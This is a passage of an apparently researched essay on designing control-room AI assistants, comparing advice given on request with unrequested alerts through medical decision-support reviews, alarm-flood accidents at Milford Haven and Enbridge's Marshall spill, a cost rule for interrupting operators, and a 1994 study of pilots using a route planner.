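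People who ask for help can still get a wrong answer. At 15:09 a MISO engineer correctly suspected that an outage on a line in southern Ohio was stopping the software from working, and asked the operator about it. The operator mistakenly said the line was in service, and the engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to make the model work on that assumption. An AI assistant with an out-of-date model of the grid could mislead its user in the same way.

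### Do doctors use advice they have to look for?

Medicine has by far the most trials of computer advice to busy professionals. The best-known result comes from Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*. They reviewed 70 randomised trials in real clinical settings, with about 6,000 clinicians and 130,000 patients. Each trial tested a system that used a patient's details to produce advice, such as to start a drug. Kawamoto and colleagues checked which of 15 features were associated with a significant improvement in practice.

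Seventy-five per cent of the systems succeeded when clinicians received the advice automatically, but none did when clinicians had to seek it out. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 37 to 84 percentage points. Automatic delivery was also the strongest of four features that independently predicted success. Kawamoto and colleagues think it works better because it saves clinicians the effort of finding the advice.

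The finding that no system succeeded when clinicians had to consult it probably rests on very few trials. Of the 71 comparisons in the dataset, 48 succeeded. If all 48 successes came from automatic systems, and those succeeded 75 per cent of the time, there were about 64 automatic systems, which leaves roughly seven that clinicians had to consult. Seven failures out of seven is still a bad record, but with so few systems, other faults could explain it.

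Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues didn't find the effect in a larger analysis of 162 randomised trials, *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (2013). They counted 94 systems (58 per cent) as effective, meaning that the system significantly improved its main outcome, or at least half of its outcomes where there were several. One of the six factors they chose in advance as most likely to matter was whether advice appeared automatically in the clinician's workflow. It showed no significant association with success, so they dropped it from the final model.

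They also criticised Kawamoto and colleagues for testing 15 features on a dataset with only 23 failed systems, which makes chance findings and inflated estimates more likely. By the critics' rule of thumb of ten failures per feature tested, the earlier work would have needed 460 studies.

In the larger analysis, systems that put advice inside electronic charts or ordering software had about a third of the odds of success of other systems (odds ratio 0.37, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.80). Roshanov and colleagues suggest that a prompt is less effective when it appears among many others, and cite estimates that clinicians override as many as 96 per cent of alerts. If they're right, automatic advice may have worked well when it was rare and less well as it became more common.

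A null result in such an analysis doesn't prove that automatic delivery makes no difference. The trials compared each system with usual care, not with the same system without one feature, and Roshanov and colleagues warn against treating their findings as head-to-head tests. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018), which Roshanov co-authored, later reported evidence in favor of automatic delivery, contradicting the 2013 result. The question is still open, though nothing in these reviews suggests that advice is more likely to succeed when clinicians have to look for it.

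None of this measures how often clinicians ask. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) comes closer. It pooled 55 studies of 3,607 clinicians and other providers, who used the systems on 34.2 per cent of the occasions when they could have. This isn't a rate of asking, because some of the systems had to be opened while others appeared automatically and could be ignored. The figure also varied greatly between studies, and only one in eight otherwise eligible studies reported use. Kouri and colleagues recorded 52 features, including automatic delivery, which was not one of the two that significantly predicted use.

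These numbers shouldn't be applied directly to control-room design. Many of the medical systems remind doctors of routine steps, such as screening tests, and the patient's visit already prompts the doctor to think about that patient. A grid operator has no such prompt and must notice one developing fault among thousands of normal readings, which makes asking less likely. On the other hand, the operator sits in front of the same screens all shift and trains for emergencies with a team, so opening the assistant should take less effort than it does in a crowded clinic. The medical evidence shows that a useful system can fail because people have to seek its advice, but it can't be used to predict how often this will happen in a control room.

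### Confidence is an unreliable reason to ask

People consult an assistant when they feel unsure, so they may not ask when they are wrong without knowing it. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) tested when people ask for advice in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*. They asked 200 American adults to plan four events, including a staff retreat and a camping trip, and let them press a button for advice written by GPT-4. Participants requested advice for 81 per cent of the events. They asked more often when they had less confidence in their own planning and more confidence in the AI.

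That is a high rate, but the experiment had already removed most of what stops people asking. The button was on the screen beside the task, and every participant knew they had a plan to write. The researchers also wrote the question to the AI, because people differ in how well they can prompt. An operator has none of this help when an overload is still 20 minutes away.

Asking when unsure is a sensible policy if low confidence goes with error. FirstEnergy's operators were confident when they were wrong, and trusted their own picture of the grid over several callers. Answers from an AI can also weaken the link between low confidence and error. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films and could decline to answer. The questions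 were chosen so that the AI's advice would almost always be wrong. In the experiment that recorded confidence, which had no money at stake, people without AI averaged 29.6 for confidence and got 28 per cent of the questions right. With AI available, confidence rose to 75.9 and accuracy fell to 10 per cent.

A control-room operator who gets a fluent wrong answer may lose the doubt that would have led to a follow-up question or a look at another instrument. This could affect follow-up questions more than initial ones. Colombatto and colleagues found a similar effect when they randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

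Higher stakes don't necessarily make people ask for help more. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid people ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, the average number of requests over six questions fell from 5.44 to 4.93 in one experiment and from 5.27 to 4.53 in another. Asking less was the better choice in these experiments because the advice was bad. With a good assistant, people who asked less would get fewer answers right.

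### How much can asking save?

A simple model shows why the chance of asking matters so much. It is an illustration, with made-up numbers. Let *e* be the operator's error rate without help, *q* the chance that the operator asks when about to make an error, and *r* the chance that the answer corrects the error. Then:

remaining error = *e*(1 − *qr*)

Suppose an operator would get 10 per cent of decisions wrong without help, and asking the assistant would prevent each of those errors 90 per cent of the time. If the operator asks in 30 per cent of the cases they would otherwise get wrong, 7.3 per cent of all decisions are still wrong. If they ask in 80 per cent of those cases, 2.8 per cent of all decisions are still wrong.

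Better answers do little for an operator who seldom asks. If the operator consults the assistant before only 30 per cent of errors (*q* = 0.3), even an assistant that corrects all of those leaves an error rate of 7 per cent. An assistant that corrects only half, but is consulted before 80 per cent of errors, leaves 6 per cent. Developers may therefore prevent more errors by getting operators to consult the assistant more often than by improving its accuracy.

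Researchers can easily overestimate *q* from a usage log. Suppose an operator makes 100 decisions and consults the assistant on 50 of them. Ten of the 100 would be wrong without help, but the operator feels sure about seven of those ten and asks about only three. The rate of asking in the log is 50 per cent, while *q* is 0.3. Researchers can estimate *q* only if they know which decisions would have gone wrong without help, which is feasible in a simulator but very hard in a live control room.

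*q* depends on whether the operator suspects a problem and has time to ask, while a badly aimed question lowers *r*. Suppose the operator suspects a problem in 70 per cent of the cases that matter, has time to ask in 70 per cent of those, and then asks the right question 70 per cent of the time. If answers to the right questions correct 90 per cent of errors and answers to the wrong ones correct none, the remaining error is 6.9 per cent. Nearly two thirds of the errors the assistant could have corrected remain, even though each of the three steps succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

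The model leaves out the harm an answer can do when someone would have decided correctly without it, and this harm was most of what happened in the film experiments. It also treats the operator's own error rate as fixed, which defenders of ask-only assistants dispute.

### Does having to ask keep operators engaged?

They argue that an operator who must ask has to keep following the plant, form a view of what is wrong and decide what is worth asking. That effort might lower *e* itself. The operator can also finish a phone call or a switching step before asking. On this view, operators whose assistant volunteers everything come to wait for messages, much as FirstEnergy's operators did.

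There is little evidence that people treat an answer more critically because they asked for it. Marcoccia and colleagues let participants request AI advice in one experiment and displayed it automatically in the next, which was otherwise the same. Without AI, people declined to answer between 32 and 41 per cent of the questions. This fell to 2 per cent (8 per cent with money at stake) when they could request advice, and to 1 per cent (7 per cent with money at stake) when the advice appeared automatically. Accuracy was slightly higher with requested advice (11 and 16 per cent, against 7 and 14), but these were separate experiments and the difference is too small to support a conclusion.

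The results from the event planners support the same conclusion. Colombatto and colleagues had deleted one key step from each of the AI's plans before the study. Participants who chose to get advice, or who relied on it heavily, wrote more detailed plans. But even though they had asked for the advice, they didn't check it thoroughly and missed key information.

The participants in these studies were online volunteers answering film trivia. Licensed reactor operators have training, colleagues and instruments to check an answer against, so the argument could still hold in control rooms. But its defenders need to show the benefit, since these studies didn't find it.

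The argument is stronger for the time before anyone asks for help. An operator who knows that no warning will come has a reason to keep checking the lines. Neither experiment tested this, because both gave people a task and told them to start. But control rooms have alarms because nobody can watch every reading at once. Without alarms, FirstEnergy's operators would have had to continuously scan many readings by hand, across many separate displays.

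Operators benefit from controlling when the assistant speaks, because an assistant that never speaks first can't interrupt a switching operation. But waiting to be asked can delay a warning. If the assistant forecasts an overload 20 minutes away, an operator who is told immediately has 20 minutes to act, while one who asks 15 minutes later has five. Whether avoiding interruptions justifies the delay depends on how much harm an interruption does and how often it turns out to be unnecessary.

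## When is an unrequested message worth the interruption?

Control-room operators have dealt with unrequested messages for decades, because every alarm is one. Alarms have failed in two ways. At a Welsh refinery in 1994, operators received more alarms than they could read. In 2010, staff at a pipeline control centre in Canada read and discussed the alarms but wrongly concluded that nothing had leaked.

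### Too many to read: Milford Haven

Engineers had a reason to install few alarms when each one needed its own lamp and wiring. Software alarms cost almost nothing to add, so a modern plant can have thousands, and a single fault can set off dozens. If a pump stops, the flow drops, the pressure falls, the tank upstream fills and something downstream overheats, and each of these changes may trigger its own alarm. Engineers call this an alarm flood.

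The usual limits on alarms are in ISA-18.2, the American standard on alarm management, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of industrial equipment users. Under ISA-18.2, an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes is acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood, and the target is to spend less than 1 per cent of the time in that state. EEMUA 191 also has a scale for the ten minutes after a major upset. Fewer than ten alarms should be manageable, 20 to 100 are hard to cope with, and with more than 100 the operator will very likely stop using the alarm system. These benchmarks are rough because an alarm that takes five seconds to deal with counts the same as one that takes half an hour.

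The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven was far beyond these limits on 24 July 1994, after a thunderstorm disrupted the plant. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists among the causes a closed valve that the control system showed as open. Liquid backed up behind it and eventually overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off waste gas. The drum's outlet pipe broke, about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped, and the explosion injured 26 people.

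According to the executive's full investigation report, published in 1997, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had divided the alarms equally, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the ISA-18.2 threshold for an alarm flood.

HSE also found that the control panel's graphics gave no proper overview of the process, and that staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Operators without an overview have to piece together the state of the plant from the alarms, so poor displays make a flood of alarms worse. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, concludes that a plant should document the operator's response to each alarm and have no more alarms than the operator can effectively monitor.

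An AI assistant could help during an alarm flood by tracing 40 alarms to one stuck valve, but if it merely adds its diagnosis to the alarm list, the operator has a 41st message to read. Limits on message rates make sense only if they count everything that reaches one person. A vendor who tests an assistant by itself may find one message every ten minutes acceptable, even though the plant's alarms have already brought the operator to the limit.

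### Alarms explained away: the Marshall oil spill

Enbridge, a Canadian company, operated an oil pipeline called Line 6B across Michigan from a control centre in Edmonton. At 17:58 on 25 July 2010, in the last minute of a planned shutdown, the pipe ruptured near the town of Marshall. *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives an almost minute-by-minute account.

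Three alarms appeared at once. About five minutes later, the operators received a leak alarm of the type that indicates the largest leaks. It came from software that compares the meter readings with a calculation of how much oil should be flowing. The control centre's specialist in such alarms concluded that the cause was column separation, a bubble of vapour that forms where the pressure in a pipe is too low. The alarm cleared within minutes, and the operators stopped worrying. But these alarms always clear after a shutdown, because the oil stops flowing.

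Staff restarted the line at 04:04 the next morning and again at 07:20, and leak alarms returned both times. Before the second attempt, the specialist then on duty called the alarm "false", saying the software was unreliable during column separation. At 11:17, more than 17 hours after the rupture, a gas company worker phoned to report oil in a creek, and staff closed the valves a minute later. The pipe had released about 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres), 81 per cent of it pumped into the line during the two restarts.

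The explanation was hard to refute because a rupture can produce the same indication. According to the NTSB, the software indicates column separation whenever there is a void in the line, including one left by a large loss of oil. The indication was therefore not evidence that the pipe was intact.

Other evidence pointed to a leak. Column separation usually occurs at high points, but the land around Marshall is fairly flat, and the line's three earlier cases had all been elsewhere. A vapour bubble should disappear as oil fills the pipe. A shift lead estimated that this would take about 20 minutes, but after nearly an hour of pumping the pressure just past Marshall had barely risen. Oil was entering the line at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal at the far end had received only 71,062 gallons. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown or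 it was leaking.

The wording of the advice made things worse. According to their own flowchart, the specialists should have reported that the software was unreliable and left the decision about starting the line to the operator. But control-room staff expected a verdict of "valid" or "false", so an alarm that the software could neither confirm nor rule out was treated as false.

Enbridge had made the same mistake in 1991, when its staff attributed alarms to column separation and faulty instruments while they pumped oil into a ruptured line in Minnesota for more than an hour. The company then adopted a rule that operators must shut down a line if they can't explain abnormal readings within ten minutes. In 2010, staff used a draft procedure that started the ten-minute count only after the estimated filling time had passed. Canada's National Energy Board also found that Enbridge had not followed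 approved procedures.

More alarms would have done little good, since staff had already discussed the existing ones for hours. A better message might have given them a way to test the reassuring explanation, for instance that the pressure should recover within 20 minutes if the cause was a vapour bubble. Better practice might also have helped, because operators rehearsed leaks on simulators that didn't reproduce the leak alarm, so they had never practised responding to it.

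### Why a good detector can be mostly wrong

Enbridge's staff had some reason for their doubts. One specialist told the NTSB that column separation accounted for three out of five calls about leak alarms in a typical shift. In Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*, pipeline expert Richard Kuprewicz estimated the share of false alarms at 99 in 100. Even quite good software can produce a share that high.

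Suppose that 1 check in 1,000 involves a real fault. The detector catches 95 per cent of faults, and it raises an alarm on 2 per cent of normal checks. In 100,000 checks, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, about 4.5 per cent, are real. Normal checks outnumber faults by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces far more false alarms than real ones. If the detector runs every five minutes, the operator gets about six false alarms a day and a real one roughly every four days.

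Catching more faults would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught every fault, the share would be 4.8 per cent. Cutting false alarms from 2 per cent of normal checks to 0.1 per cent would raise it to 49 per cent.

Developers could also have the system wait for a second alarm before it interrupts anyone. If errors on successive checks are independent, two false alarms in a row occur on only 0.04 per cent of normal checks (0.02 × 0.02), while a real fault sets off two alarms in a row about 90 per cent of the time. About 69 per cent of double alarms would then be real. But errors often have a lasting cause. During the first restart of Line 6B, the specialist realised that nobody had set up the software for some closed valves at another pump station. An error like that can set off the same false alarm repeatedly, in which case a second alarm is no evidence of a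 real fault.

The absence of an alarm is much more informative than an alarm. When the detector gives no alarm, the chance of a fault is 5 in 97,907, or about 1 in 20,000, so an operator could reasonably rely on that result even while doubting every alarm.

### What false alarms and misses do to the operator

In 2001, Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, proposed distinguishing between compliance and reliance. False alarms erode compliance, and missed events erode reliance.

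*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tested this with people who flew simulated drones. The participants had to complete a mission, watch the ground and monitor the aircraft's systems. One group had no automated aid and another had a perfect one. Two more groups had an aid that was 60 per cent reliable, set either to give false alerts or to miss failures. The results fitted Meyer's model. People whose aid missed failures looked away from the ground task, and people whose aid gave false alerts were slower to turn to the aircraft's systems when an alert came.

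In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that compliance and reliance aren't completely separate. They had 32 students do a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated aid. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance. False alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more. One plausible reason is that people notice nearly every false alarm but may never learn about a miss.

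A detector like the one in the table is almost always right when it stays silent, but after 20 false alarms the operator may stop trusting its silence too and go back to checking everything by hand.

Wickens and Dixon (2007) pooled 20 studies in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* and found that people did worse with an aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70 per cent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75 per cent, and warns that people may continue to depend on a less reliable aid even when they would do better to ignore it. In the pooled studies, reliability mattered more when workload was high, probably because busy people relied on the aid to free their attention for other tasks.

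A control room shouldn't adopt the 70 per cent figure as a pass mark. The figure is the share of all judgements that are correct, and it comes from experiments in which faults are much more common than in a real plant. The detector in the table is right on 98 per cent of its checks, so it would easily pass, yet 95 per cent of its alarms are false. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had a similar difficulty with a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft, whose accuracy could be very high or very low depending on how analysts calculated it. A company buying an assistant would learn more from the share of its alerts that are real and the number of false alerts per shift.

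### A rule for speaking up

An alert that is usually wrong may still be worth sending if a correct one prevents a disaster. A standard way to weigh this trade-off comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999). Its example is LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

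The rule gives each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that represents how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the service, then:

expected utility of acting = *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

expected utility of doing nothing = *p* × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(nothing, unwanted)

The program should choose the option with the highest expected value. A needless question usually bothers people less than a needless action, but a welcome question is less useful than having the job done, so asking is best at middling probabilities. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wants action and 0.8 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 and 0.6 in the same two cases. If *p* is the probability that the user wants action, the program should do nothing when *p* is below 0.25, ask when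 it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and act when it is higher.

An advisory assistant can't operate the plant, so its decision is simply whether to send a message. Let *p* now be the chance that the message is right, *B* the benefit if it is right, *C* the harm if it is wrong, and *I* the cost of the interruption, which the operator pays either way. If silence counts as zero, the expected value of sending the message is:

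*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *I*

This is positive when *p*(*B* + *C*) is greater than *C* + *I*. So the assistant should send the message if:

*p* > (*C* + *I*)/(*B* + *C*)

With *B* = 10, *C* = 4 and *I* = 1, the threshold is 5/14, or 0.36. If the operator is partway through a switching operation and *I* rises to 5, the threshold rises to 9/14, or 0.64. An assistant that is 50 per cent sure should interrupt in the first case but not in the second. If *I* is greater than *B*, the threshold is above 1, and the assistant shouldn't interrupt even when it is certain.

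A large benefit can make alarms worth sending even when most of them are false. The detector in the table is right in 4.5 per cent of its alarms. With *C* = 4 and *I* = 1, those alarms are still worth sending if *B* is above about 106, and preventing a blackout could easily be worth more than 106 brief interruptions.

That result justifies too many messages, because the rule leaves out the effect of each message on later ones. *B* applies only if the operator acts on the message. If the operator acts on only a fraction *a* of messages, whether right or wrong, *B* and *C* are both multiplied by *a*, while the harm from the interruption, *I*, stays the same. The threshold becomes (*C* + *I*/*a*)/(*B* + *C*). For an operator who ignores three messages in four, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.36 to 0.57. A false alarm can therefore make later messages less worth sending if it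 leads the operator to ignore more of them.

*C* is usually larger for a recommendation than for an alert, because a wrong recommendation can lead to a wrong switching order, whereas a wrong alert leads to an unnecessary check. An assistant's confidence might therefore be high enough to justify warning of an overload but not proposing a remedy.

All four quantities are hard to estimate in a control room. LookOut could learn from ordinary use because it could detect whether the user went on to open the calendar. A power grid has few serious overloads to learn from, and estimates of *p* are least reliable in unusual conditions. *B* should include only the harm that the operator wouldn't have prevented without the message, which nobody can observe directly. In the example of the two transmission lines, the ordinary alarm would sound at minute 20, so the benefit of a message at minute 0 is the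 extra 20 minutes, not the whole value of keeping the city supplied. *C* depends on how a busy operator responds to a wrong message. *I* depends on what the operator is doing at that moment, and the assistant has no data on some activities, such as a conversation with the next desk.

The rule also doesn't specify whose interests count. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. A grid operator who did this might choose an assistant that interrupts less often than the public would want, because the operator would feel every interruption while the public would suffer most of the harm from a blackout.

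Emergencies give reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold for interrupting an operator. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold. But a user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, which lowers it. An operator in an emergency is both concentrating and in a hurry, so a designer can't assume that the assistant should volunteer either more or fewer suggestions.

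### Choosing the moment and the manner

The choice is seldom between interrupting now and staying silent for good. If an overload is 20 minutes away, the assistant can wait two minutes for the operator to finish a switching step, and the operator still has 18 minutes' notice. McFarlane (2002) compared four ways of interrupting people:

- Immediate: the interruption takes over at once.
- Negotiated: the system signals that something is waiting, and the person decides when to deal with it.
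- Mediated: software judges when the person is free enough.
- Scheduled: interruptions come at fixed times that the person knows in advance.

Volunteers played a computer game while a second task, matching shapes and colours, kept interrupting them. No method was best on every measure. Negotiation generally gave the best performance, but people sometimes put off the second task, and immediate interruption got them to start it more promptly. A control-room assistant could reasonably use negotiation for an overload 20 minutes away and immediate interruption for one two minutes away. However, the game was much simpler than control-room work, and putting off the second task could not cause a blackout.

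Horvitz and LookOut's other developers also recorded how long people spent on an email before opening the calendar, and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a limit. LookOut could then delay its offer until the user had probably finished reading. *Precision Proactivity* (Lepine, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews other research, which suggests that help works better at natural breaks between tasks. A pause in activity is a poor sign of such a break, because someone who has stopped typing may be reading or planning.

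Parasuraman and Miller (2004) tested an aid's manner as well as its timing in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*. Sixteen people, some of them pilots, did several flight tasks in a simulator with an aid that helped them diagnose engine faults. The aid was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The polite form gave notice before it offered advice and let people finish what they were doing. The rude form cut in without notice and urged them on to the next step too soon. People diagnosed faults better with the polite form at both levels of reliability. They did about as well with the polite aid at 60 per cent as with the rude one at 80.

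Sixteen is a small sample, but the size of the effect suggests that developers can gain a lot by improving an assistant's manner alone. Politeness also raised people's trust, even in the aid that was wrong 40 per cent of the time, and Wickens and Dixon found that aids that unreliable do more harm than good. An operator may therefore trust a courteous assistant more than its record justifies.

Language models can also volunteer material inside an answer. Lepine and colleagues studied this with 34 finance professionals who used GPT-4o for a complex valuation. They used the transcripts to estimate two kinds of mental load. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task, and extraneous load from the way information is presented, for example when someone has to pick the relevant part out of a rambling reply. They compared these estimates with the quality of each part of the finished work,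 across 1,178 observations.

People who used more of the AI's content produced better work. Higher cognitive load was associated with worse work, about three times as strongly for extraneous load as for intrinsic load. The strongest predictor of decline was the model switching to a different part of the task unprompted. Less experienced professionals gained more from the AI's content but also lost more from extraneous load. Once a conversation became cluttered, it tended to stay that way.

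These are associations, and everyone used the same talkative model, so the study can't establish how people would have done with a quieter one. Lepine and colleagues also stress that their load figures are estimates from text, not measurements of what people felt. They chose this method partly because asking people to fill in a questionnaire such as the NASA-TLX would have interrupted the work.

An assistant that speaks only when asked can also distract operators with unrequested information. An operator who asks how heavily a line is loaded might get the number followed by three paragraphs about voltages at another substation. Those voltages probably don't belong in the answer, but a coming overload clearly does, and a strictly literal answer could leave it out. Developers therefore need a threshold for unrequested content even in an assistant that never starts an exchange.

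## What happened when requested and automatic advice were compared directly?

Few researchers have compared the effects of giving people the same advice on request and unasked. The most detailed test is more than 30 years old and studied airline pilots. Another studied radiologists, and a 2026 experiment looked at how clients see an expert who either calls on an AI or works under its automatic checks. None of these studies took place in a control room, but a pilot rerouting around a storm has a lot in common with a grid operator working around a lost line. Both search a large network for a route that is safe and not too costly, and both depend on forecasts that may be wrong.

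### Thirty pilots and three versions of a planner

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied how pilots change an aircraft's route after take-off because of weather, traffic or a fault on board. They built a planning program with two screens. One showed a map with the aircraft, its route, the current weather and the forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed the turbulence on each leg and compared up to four routes by arrival time, remaining fuel and distance.

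The program came in three versions:

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another. The computer worked out the fuel, arrival times and best altitudes, but it never proposed a route.
- The request version added a route finder. The pilot chose a destination and the most turbulence and rain he would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits.
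- The automatic version had all of these tools, and a computed route was already on the screen when the case opened. The computer assumed that the pilot wanted no turbulence and no rain. The experimenters told pilots that they could accept this route, keep the original one or make their own.

The request version waits to be asked, and the automatic version opens with a recommendation. Both use the same weather data and route finder, so they differ only in whether a route appears before the pilot asks. This is close to a fair test of the two approaches, and the makers of control-room products haven't published one.

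The 30 pilots, all men, came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten to each version. Each pilot spent about half of a three-hour session learning the program, then worked through four cases while thinking aloud.

An experimenter read out each case and asked the pilot to decide what the aircraft should do. Pilots didn't have to notice problems unaided and had no second task that a message could interrupt. The experiment therefore leaves out both the main benefit of a proactive assistant, earlier warning, and its main drawback, interruption. It tests how a plan on the screen affects the judgement of someone who already knows that a decision is due.

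| What pilots did, out of ten in each group | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 1: explored more than one kind of route in detail | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Case 2: did not take the more efficient northern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Case 2: explored both directions in detail | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
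| Case 3: explored more than one kind of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Case 4: chose the shorter northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Case 4: explored more than one kind of route in detail | 6 | 5 | 9 |

A "kind" of route here means a general direction, such as north or south of the storm, so two slightly different northern routes count as one kind.

### When the computer's route was good

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms too high to fly over blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went north of it. Of the 20 who could get a computed route, 18 took the computer's route, which turned towards the destination soon after passing the storm. Six of the ten who sketched their own routes stayed further north for longer.

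The pilots' spoken comments show why. A pilot sketching his route one leg at a time had to choose at a navigation point whether to keep north or start turning south. He zoomed in to decide and saw how close the shorter leg ran to the forecast storm. Several sketchers then wondered what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted. Pilots with a computed route mostly looked at it on the national map, checked the fuel and arrival time, and accepted it.

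Layton and colleagues didn't count this as an error, since all the northern routes were reasonable. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts. But they admitted they hadn't realised Case 1 would show this, because they too hadn't thought hard enough about the uncertainty.

The sketchers' extra care also led two of them to leave the original route later than they should have, which wasted fuel. Finding the best of so many possible turning points is tedious for a person but easy for a route finder.

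Having to ask was no obstacle in this case, since nine of the ten pilots in the request group ended up with the computer's route. But an experimenter had just told them about a storm. The request group may have looked a little more closely than the automatic group, since nine of them displayed the jet routes (the marked airways between navigation points), compared with five in the automatic group, but this didn't change which route they chose.

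Case 2, from Oakland to Joliet, allowed a detour in either of two directions. The southern detour ran into headwinds, but it was tempting because the storm looked smaller on that side. Four sketchers chose it, which used about 3 per cent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three sketchers never opened the map's wind display, so they didn't know about the headwinds.

Pilots in the request group were even less likely to check the wind map, and only three opened it. Yet nine chose the northern route, so at least six picked the right route without seeing the map that explained why it was right. This did no harm here because the computer's route was good.

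### When the computer's route was poor

Layton and colleagues designed Case 3 to find out what pilots would do with bad advice. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered over a large area. The route finder treated the forecast as certain. When it searched for a route with no turbulence or rain, it produced one to the east that passed between two severe storms, which might well have merged by the time the aircraft arrived. A search that allowed light turbulence and rain produced a much better route to the west.

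The automatic version always suggested the eastern route first, because the strict limits were its default. The request version gave different routes depending on the question. Pilots got the poor route if they asked for perfectly smooth, dry air and the better one if they would accept a few bumps.

Four pilots in the automatic group chose the eastern route, compared with three in the request group and one in the sketching group. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group had worked out at least one other kind of route in detail, compared with only three in the request group, so blind trust in the computer doesn't seem to explain the automatic group's choices.

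Several pilots in the automatic group made the same mistake. They noted the computer's eastern route, then produced a western one by sketching it or changing the limits. They rejected the western route because the turbulence display showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes during its last third. They saw no other plausible option and went back to the eastern route, but showed no sign of having considered how uncertain the weather around it was. They didn't scrutinize the eastern route in the same way as the western one. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

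Exploring alternatives therefore offers little protection if pilots still fall back on the computer's plan. The exploration count may also overstate how much the automatic group explored. Its pilots began with an eastern route on the screen, so they could count as exploring two kinds of route after producing a single western one, whereas pilots in the request group had to generate both.

Even so, the results point against the argument that having to ask keeps people engaged. In Case 3 the request group explored the fewest alternatives. It also tended to look at the least information: one of its ten pilots opened the wind display, compared with five in the automatic group, and six looked at the weather fronts, compared with eight. Layton and colleagues found no statistically clear difference in the use of these displays. Pilots who have set the limits themselves may feel that they have already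 done the judging.

Pilots who were given no computed route sometimes chose badly too. The only sketcher who chose the eastern route did so by repeatedly picking whichever next point looked furthest from a storm, without comparing whole routes. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Another sketcher flew east around the entire storm system and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. Layton and colleagues conclude that the principle "avoid excessive automation in order to keep the person involved in the task" is too simple. They also think that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation to help a designer, who needs to know which display led the pilot to skip which check.

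Case 4 was easier because there was only one storm, near Dallas, between Albuquerque and New Orleans. The northern detour was shorter, but the storm was drifting north, and pilots normally pass on the side a storm is moving away from. The southern detour used about 2 per cent more fuel and took three minutes longer. The sketching and request groups made identical choices. Two more pilots in the automatic group than in either of the others took the computer's northern route, but that difference is too small to mean much. The version of the program hardly mattered because there were so few sensible routes, and pilots mostly differed in how much extra fuel they would use to be safe.

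### How much ten pilots per group can tell

The final choices of the request and automatic groups never differed by more than two pilots. The sketching and request groups differed by seven in Case 1, three in Case 2, two in Case 3 and none in Case 4. The larger gap was therefore between pilots who had a computed route and those who didn't. Once the route was on the screen, it made little visible difference whether the pilot had asked for it.

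The groups were so small that the comparison could have missed a real difference. In Case 3, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between three in ten and four in ten runs from about 28 percentage points in favour of automatic advice to about 45 points against it. If the true rates were 30 and 40 per cent, an experimenter would need roughly 350 pilots in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

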